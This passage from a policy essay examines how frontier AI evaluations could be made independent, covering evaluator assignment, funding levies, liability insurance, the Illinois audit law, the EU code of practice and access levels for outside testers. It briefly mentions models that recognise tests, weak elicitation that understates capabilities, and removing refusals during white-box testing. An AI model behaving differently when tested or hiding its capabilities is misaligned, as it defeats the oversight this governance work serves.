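Assignment attacks the problem most directly. If the oversight body picks the evaluator, the developer can't reward leniency with another contract.

After the 2008 financial crisis, US Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, and Congress told the SEC to study the idea. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report set out three options, including an assignment system, and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. The SEC held the roundtable the next year but never introduced assignment. The agencies and many of their clients had reasons to prefer the existing market.

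The best objection to assignment is that it gives the oversight body a lot of power. Officials could send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival. They could also choose badly, because they know less than the developer about which evaluators are competent. Developers also have a legitimate concern that an evaluator with weak security could leak a model worth billions of dollars.

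Choosing evaluators at random would address much of this problem. The body could approve evaluators for each type of risk, draw one at random and appoint it for two years. The developer could object on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and the body would publish its decision. If only one evaluator qualified, the body would have to rely instead on re-running more of that evaluator's tests.

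The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation to accredit evaluators, fund them and keep them independent. This would be simpler than creating several bodies, but evaluators would depend on one organisation for their money and their right to work, and would be reluctant to criticise it. Evaluators should at least be able to appeal to someone outside the clearinghouse.

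### A common fund or public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose paying the assigned evaluator from an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that at 2025 spending levels each company would owe between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for their financial audits. Contributions would rise with spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

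An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the conditions for evaluators, and select and pay them. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring together the first contributors.

Contributions would be fairer if they were based on total spending on AI development, including rented computing, rather than on capital spending. Developers that rent their computing power from cloud companies have little capital spending.

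The more serious objection is that evaluators paid from a fund, though independent of any one developer, would still depend on developers as a group, who might all prefer quick and lenient evaluations. As with an industry-funded overseer, the law would therefore have to make the payments compulsory and keep developers out of decisions about evaluators. Gujarat's present scheme works roughly like this, since each plant has to pay a fixed price for an auditor it didn't choose.

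Public money would avoid dependence on the industry altogether. It suits classified tests, where the government is the main user of the results, and research on methods, which no single client has much reason to fund. The best objection is that taxpayers would pay to check the products of some of the world's richest companies. Legislators can also cut the budget in any year, and evaluators who depend on ministers may avoid findings that would embarrass the government. Philanthropists have filled part of the funding gap so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider their support too small and unpredictable to sustain the field.

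For evaluations required by law, combining a compulsory levy, a random draw and a fixed fee would work better than using any of these remedies alone. The fee has to cover the cost of thorough elicitation. In Gujarat, the market price was too low to pay for the measurements, and an official fee set too low would cause the same problem.

### Putting insurers' money at risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by LawAI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of having developers select and pay IVOs. The essay was published before SB 813 passed and says the bill failed, but Newsom signed it in September. The signed version lacks the shield from lawsuits that the essay describes.

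Under compulsory insurance, a developer could not release a frontier model without cover for the harm the model might do. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster and could lose billions by misjudging a model, so it would have a reason to commission honest evaluations, charge more for dangerous models and refuse to cover the worst. It would have more at stake than an IVO, which loses at most its licence and reputation if it wrongly passes a model.

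Insurers can also correct for harm that a developer would otherwise ignore. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house protects the houses next door, but its owner doesn't benefit from that protection. A company that insures the whole street does benefit, so it has more reason to encourage fireproofing.

The obvious difficulty with insurance is setting the premium. To break even on a policy that covers $1 billion of damage, an insurer needs $1 million a year if the yearly chance of a claim is one in 1,000, but $10 million if it is one in 100. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. Evaluations would help, but nobody knows how to convert a model's score on a chemistry test into a yearly probability of disaster.

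AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which AI models their clients use, what they use them for, or whether they have the controls they promised. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their clients' security. This evidence suggests that insurers would need evaluators who are themselves inspected, and could not replace them.

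The size of the losses is a further problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. It considers larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon, all but uninsurable. An insurer also has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit. With $1 billion of cover, it loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

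*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrower mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophic risks. They could not use "pure captives", insurance companies that they own, because a captive puts no outsider's money at risk. If ordinary insurers refused to insure them, the requirement could halt AI development, which the paper calls a pyrrhic victory. Government could avoid this by encouraging developers to insure one another through a mutual company, or by threatening to make insurers share the risk in a pool.

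Nuclear power provides a precedent for both. American reactor operators own a mutual insurer, and a pool of private insurers provides $500 million of liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at roughly that level. A mutual of AI developers would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But it would have only five or six members, all competitors, and they would need an independent evaluator to examine each member's secrets. Insurance could therefore add pressure for honest evaluation of medium-sized risks, but it leaves the largest risks to government.

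### Paying for the oversight body

The body that oversees evaluators needs its own income, and existing regulators show the range of possibilities.

**Budgets of some comparable bodies**

| Body | Yearly budget | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB (auditors of listed companies) | About $400 million in 2025 | Compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million in 2024 | Mostly fees on licence holders |
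| US Food and Drug Administration | About $7 billion in 2024 | Taxes, plus industry fees for a little under half |
| US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI, then CAISSI) | $10 million in 2024 | Congress |
| California's registry of AI auditors | $5 million to $10 million (estimate for an earlier version) | Fees on auditors |

The nuclear regulator is the closest match in that it oversees a small number of companies whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly fees for some reviews and inspections. Hourly fees charge more to companies that need more attention, but they also give those companies a reason to complain about every extra question, so an AI body would do better with a fixed levy.

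The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. The fees come up for renewal every five years, and before each renewal the industry and the agency negotiate targets for how fast the agency will review drugs. Faster reviews help patients as well as companies, but AI developers would use similar negotiations to ask for shorter evaluations. The law should keep evaluation timetables out of any discussion of fees.

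An AI oversight body would be much smaller than these regulators if it only supervised evaluators. Suppose it had 60 staff at a full cost of $400,000 each, and spent $12 million a year on computing power to re-run tests. Its budget would be $36 million, which a levy of $6 million on each of six developers would cover. A company just meeting the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and the levy would be less than 0.2% of that. Paying the evaluators would cost extra. The body should keep that money in a separate account so that it can't balance its own budget by commissioning cheaper evaluations.

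Evaluators could pay a small registration fee, but they shouldn't cover the whole cost of oversight. High fees would drive out nonprofits like Tamarack and leave the work to large firms with other business to protect. Fines should not go into the body's budget, because inspectors would then benefit from finding violations. The PCAOB, for example, uses its penalties to fund accounting scholarships.

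Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers also lend engineers to help build shared testing tools, which would ease the shortage of expertise. Because those engineers would return to their employers, they should have no part in inspecting evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve some funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, which might otherwise lose out to tests for catastrophic risks.

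Whoever approves the oversight body's budget can weaken it without changing its legal powers. The PCAOB's compulsory fee protects it from the companies that pay, but the SEC approves its budget and recently cut it. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a minimum levy for five years at a time and letting the body keep a reserve worth a year's costs. The body would still have to publish its accounts and justify any increase, because developers would be required to pay the levy.

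## Bringing developers' own tests under outside review

Developers run most evaluations of frontier models themselves. A registry of outside evaluators doesn't cover that work, and a developer's own safety team can't join California's registry. A law can cover in-house testing in four ways.

**Four ways to reach in-house testing**

| Approach | Existing example | Who runs the tests | Main weakness |
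|---|---|---|---|
| Require an outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | A poor test can pass if the developer ran it as promised |
| Require outside evaluation of certain models | The EU's code of practice | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer's own results help decide which models are exempt |
| Allow in-house tests, with outsiders doing some of them | Security tests of European financial firms | Mostly the firm | Years can pass between outside tests |
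| Approve in-house staff and inspect them | Certification of Boeing aircraft | The company | Staff answer to the managers whose product they judge |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits. They only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

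The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model.

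From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days to comply. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

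The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them. Readers will learn who did the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, which methods they used and what kind of information they saw. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

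Officials may therefore know no more than the public. The Act lets them request the report, but only "with redactions". The drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some unredacted audit reports, since another clause exempts any in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests. But no clause entitles officials to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO would send its full report to the government.

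Only the attorney general can sue for violations of these duties. If a developer skips the audit, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, the most it can be made to pay is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, so a critical report would probably hurt more than the fine.

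### Compliance or truth?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a chemistry test before every release. The in-house team runs the test with few attempts and weak elicitation, the model scores poorly, and the developer publishes the score accurately. An auditor checking compliance would find that the developer had kept its promise, even though the score might badly understate what the model can do.

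The Act lets the auditor go further in one way. Section 10, the section under audit, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's published claims are true. If the developer had announced that its model "cannot help" anyone make a weapon, the auditor could report the claim as misleading.

But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a team that sincerely trusted a weak test might meet that condition. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests, and it is unclear whether the "materials" the auditor can see include the model itself.

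The Illinois audit is therefore mainly a check on compliance. It should still catch a developer that skipped a test, ignored its own threshold or left out unfavourable attempts. A conscientious auditor could learn more about whether the published results are accurate by tracing a sample of them back to the transcripts. Since the report has to describe the auditor's methods, readers can see which auditors did this.

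### Who vets the auditors?

The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it leaves the developer to judge who qualifies, with no outside approval. On a literal reading, a firm could meet the requirement with experts it had hired for some other job. The emergency management agency administers the Act but has no express power to reject an auditor, demand its working papers or bar it from future audits. The Act also sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

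Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. That would also give auditors some practice.

Illinois could fix part of this cheaply by creating a small inspection unit. Large developers already have to share the agency's costs of administering the Act, so the state could fund the unit without tax money. The legislature would need to give the unit access to unredacted reports and the power to refuse an auditor.

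### The EU's external evaluation rule

An audit can show that the in-house team followed its plan, but someone else has to test the model to find out whether the plan was good enough. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, requires this outside testing for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the European market. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

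Signatories to the code must have independent external evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. The code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management.

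The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks. Evaluators have often had much less. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

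A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This exception has three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to make the new model materially riskier.

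The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that used the exception to skip part of the assessment therefore can't become the next reference model. This stops a developer from avoiding outside tests indefinitely through a series of small improvements.

The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the exception broad and used Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic showed that Opus, its largest model, was safe and put similar safeguards on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it would have little extra to do for those two. That is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, but the developer's in-house team runs the benchmarks that help decide whether outsiders test the model. If weak elicitation lowers the scores, it hides a danger and also cancels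 the outside test that might have found it. The developer has to justify the exception to the AI Office, which should rerun the benchmarks in doubtful cases.

The other exception covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied.

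### How the AI Office is applying the code

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected the AI Office to work through its priorities gradually. According to Mätzler, the Office's first requests for information included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The European Commission reported that, at a July workshop on evaluators' qualifications, the Office presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the requirements would apply only to evaluators that developers hire. If the Office published each evaluator's score, it would have something close to a register. It could also check whether a developer that claimed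 to have found no evaluator had contacted those with good scores.

The code also gives the Office a limited view of in-house tests. For each relevant evaluation, the developer's report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more. If one transcript in ten had a serious fault, five samples would include at least one faulty one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The Office would get better evidence if it drew the samples itself.

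Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is only a first step, because developers still decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would expose these choices without dictating them. The code already requires signatories to record key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the main change would be to let the public see those decisions too.

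### Outside testers every third time

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important financial firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which a "red team" imitates the methods of real attackers against live systems. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains in *DORA* that a firm using its own staff as testers must hire external testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

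ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT* requires the authority to approve the internal testers and to verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The supplier of intelligence about likely attackers must always be external. After the test, Article 26 (Springlex, 2022) requires the authority to attest that it met the requirements, so that authorities elsewhere can recognise it.

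External threat intelligence would be easy to copy in AI. An outside chemist could choose the tasks and set the danger threshold before the in-house team started. The team could run the test without waiting for outsiders to learn its systems. This would prevent the team from choosing an easy test, although the team could still put too little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

The rule that outsiders must run every third test would need more adapting. DORA normally requires a test at least every three years, so a firm that relies on its own staff may go nine years between external tests. AI developers release models much more often, and would prefer outsiders to examine the ones least likely to cause trouble. An oversight body could therefore wait until the developer had submitted its own results, then choose a third of the tests at random for outsiders to repeat. A developer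 that understated the danger of six models in a row would have only a 9% chance, or (2/3)⁶, of avoiding a repeat test on all six.

Comparing the two sets of results would also show how reliable in-house testing is, which nobody can measure now. The repeat tests would have to happen before release for the most dangerous abilities, but could follow release for the rest.

Banning in-house tests at the largest AI companies, as DORA does for banks, would be a mistake because there are too few outside evaluators to replace the developers' teams.

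### Boeing's authorised employees

An oversight body could instead approve a developer's own testers and rely on their findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades because it has never had enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. It used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to act on its behalf, but from 2009 it let Boeing select and manage them. About 45 FAA officials oversaw Boeing's unit of about 1,500 members, or one official for every 33 members.

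Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The transport department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

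In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised employees.

In 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Some authorised employees knew about problems and did not report them. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences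 of reporting it.

Delegation still has serious defenders. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and the FAA should keep it. Air travel in the United States had become extremely safe under delegation, and the FAA could not have hired thousands of equally knowledgeable engineers.

Congress kept delegation but changed the terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each authorised employee at Boeing, and the law penalises interference by managers in their work. But an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate, for instance through decisions about pay.

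Delegation is harder for AI because Boeing's engineers had detailed rules to apply and AI testers have few. An AI oversight body might still register in-house testers to know who was responsible for each result. It should approve each tester itself, give them a private line to its inspectors and examine any new kind of test before relying on it. The developer would have to report any change made to the model after the test, since a change like the one to MCAS could invalidate the result. Even with these safeguards, the findings of registered employees shouldn't count as an outside evaluation.

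Illinois offers one useful protection for employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks. Its Act bans retaliation against them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

### How much access outsiders need

Auditors and evaluators can't check in-house tests properly if they see much less than the in-house team. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to work on it separately, since an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the others. They define three access levels by combining model access and information. These levels describe what an evaluator is allowed to see, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit supports.

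**Access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues**

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities |
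| AL3, white-box | Examine all of its inner workings and train it further | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or cases where the release depends on the result |

Deeper access can reveal things that ordinary questioning misses. Suppose a model would choose a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asked 50 times would miss that answer 95% of the time, while a grey-box evaluator could read its probability directly. With white-box access, an evaluator can also train the model to stop refusing, or search its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test.

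Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels of access match the standards the EU code accepts as "appropriate", with black-box access as the current best practice. That reading may be too generous to developers, because the code says evaluators should, where appropriate, get access to the model's internal activity and raw outputs, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that only let evaluators put questions to a powerful new model and read its answers would struggle to show that this access was adequate.

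### Models that stay inside the company

The model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal use only. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not cover it. In Illinois, developers don't have to publish a report on a model they never offer to outsiders. The regular summaries do cover internal use, but under the Act they are summaries of "any assessment", so a developer that assesses less has less to send.

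*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may apply to models that companies never release. The code is less clear about when outsiders would test such a model, because it ties the developer's report to placing a model on the market.

The AI Office is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work at a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's, as METR did at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include whether embedded evaluators should see internal-only models, logs of their use and incident records, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a release to start work, but they may grow close to the people they are assessing,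 so the workshop may discuss rotation and waiting periods.

Officials could review developers' tests themselves. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft rule that would let the Commission demand every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safeguards learns how to defeat them, and a leak would help attackers. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

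Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage similar risks. An evaluator can study a model's inner workings through a controlled connection without holding a copy of its weights. The developer can issue temporary accounts that expose only what the work requires, and record everything the evaluator does. The developer can also show the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room and hold the evaluator to a confidentiality agreement. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that evaluators must understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks, and examine ways to secure that access.

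Some of the technical solutions aren't ready. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that let an evaluator run a test without seeing the underlying secrets, but they still require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools also need to become more efficient on large computations. For now, on-site work is more practical for the most sensitive models.

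The Illinois limits on notes and copies, like those in the FRONTIER Act, protect secrets but can also lead to evidence being destroyed. A developer could instead keep the evidence, including any secrets, on its own premises while the auditor takes away a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The inspector could then use the fingerprints to check that the developer had kept the same files.

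The other objection is that outside reviews require staff time to set up accounts, supervise visits and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that companies don't renegotiate access every time. The time required is a stronger argument for reducing the burden on small developers than for excusing the largest ones.

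### Protecting people who test in good faith

Much useful testing happens after release, often without the developer's invitation. Most developers' terms of service forbid some of the methods this testing requires, such as trying to defeat safeguards, so testers need protection from reprisals.

The EU code includes a partial safe harbour. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can't take legal or technical action against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators:

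- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- don't deliberately misuse sensitive user data;
- don't deliberately endanger the public;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. It also can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission.

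But each developer writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and researchers who are turned down may not have the same protection. The duty to provide access also doesn't apply to models that are "similarly safe or safer". In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for problems other than security, such as deception.

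A law could extend the code's five conditions to anyone who tests a released model, whether or not the developer has approved them. Developers would fairly object that attackers could pose as researchers, so the law could protect everyone who runs ordinary tests, but only registered evaluators for tests that try to draw out weapons knowledge or working cyberattacks. Developers would then have a list to check before suspending an account, and small evaluators would have a reason to register.
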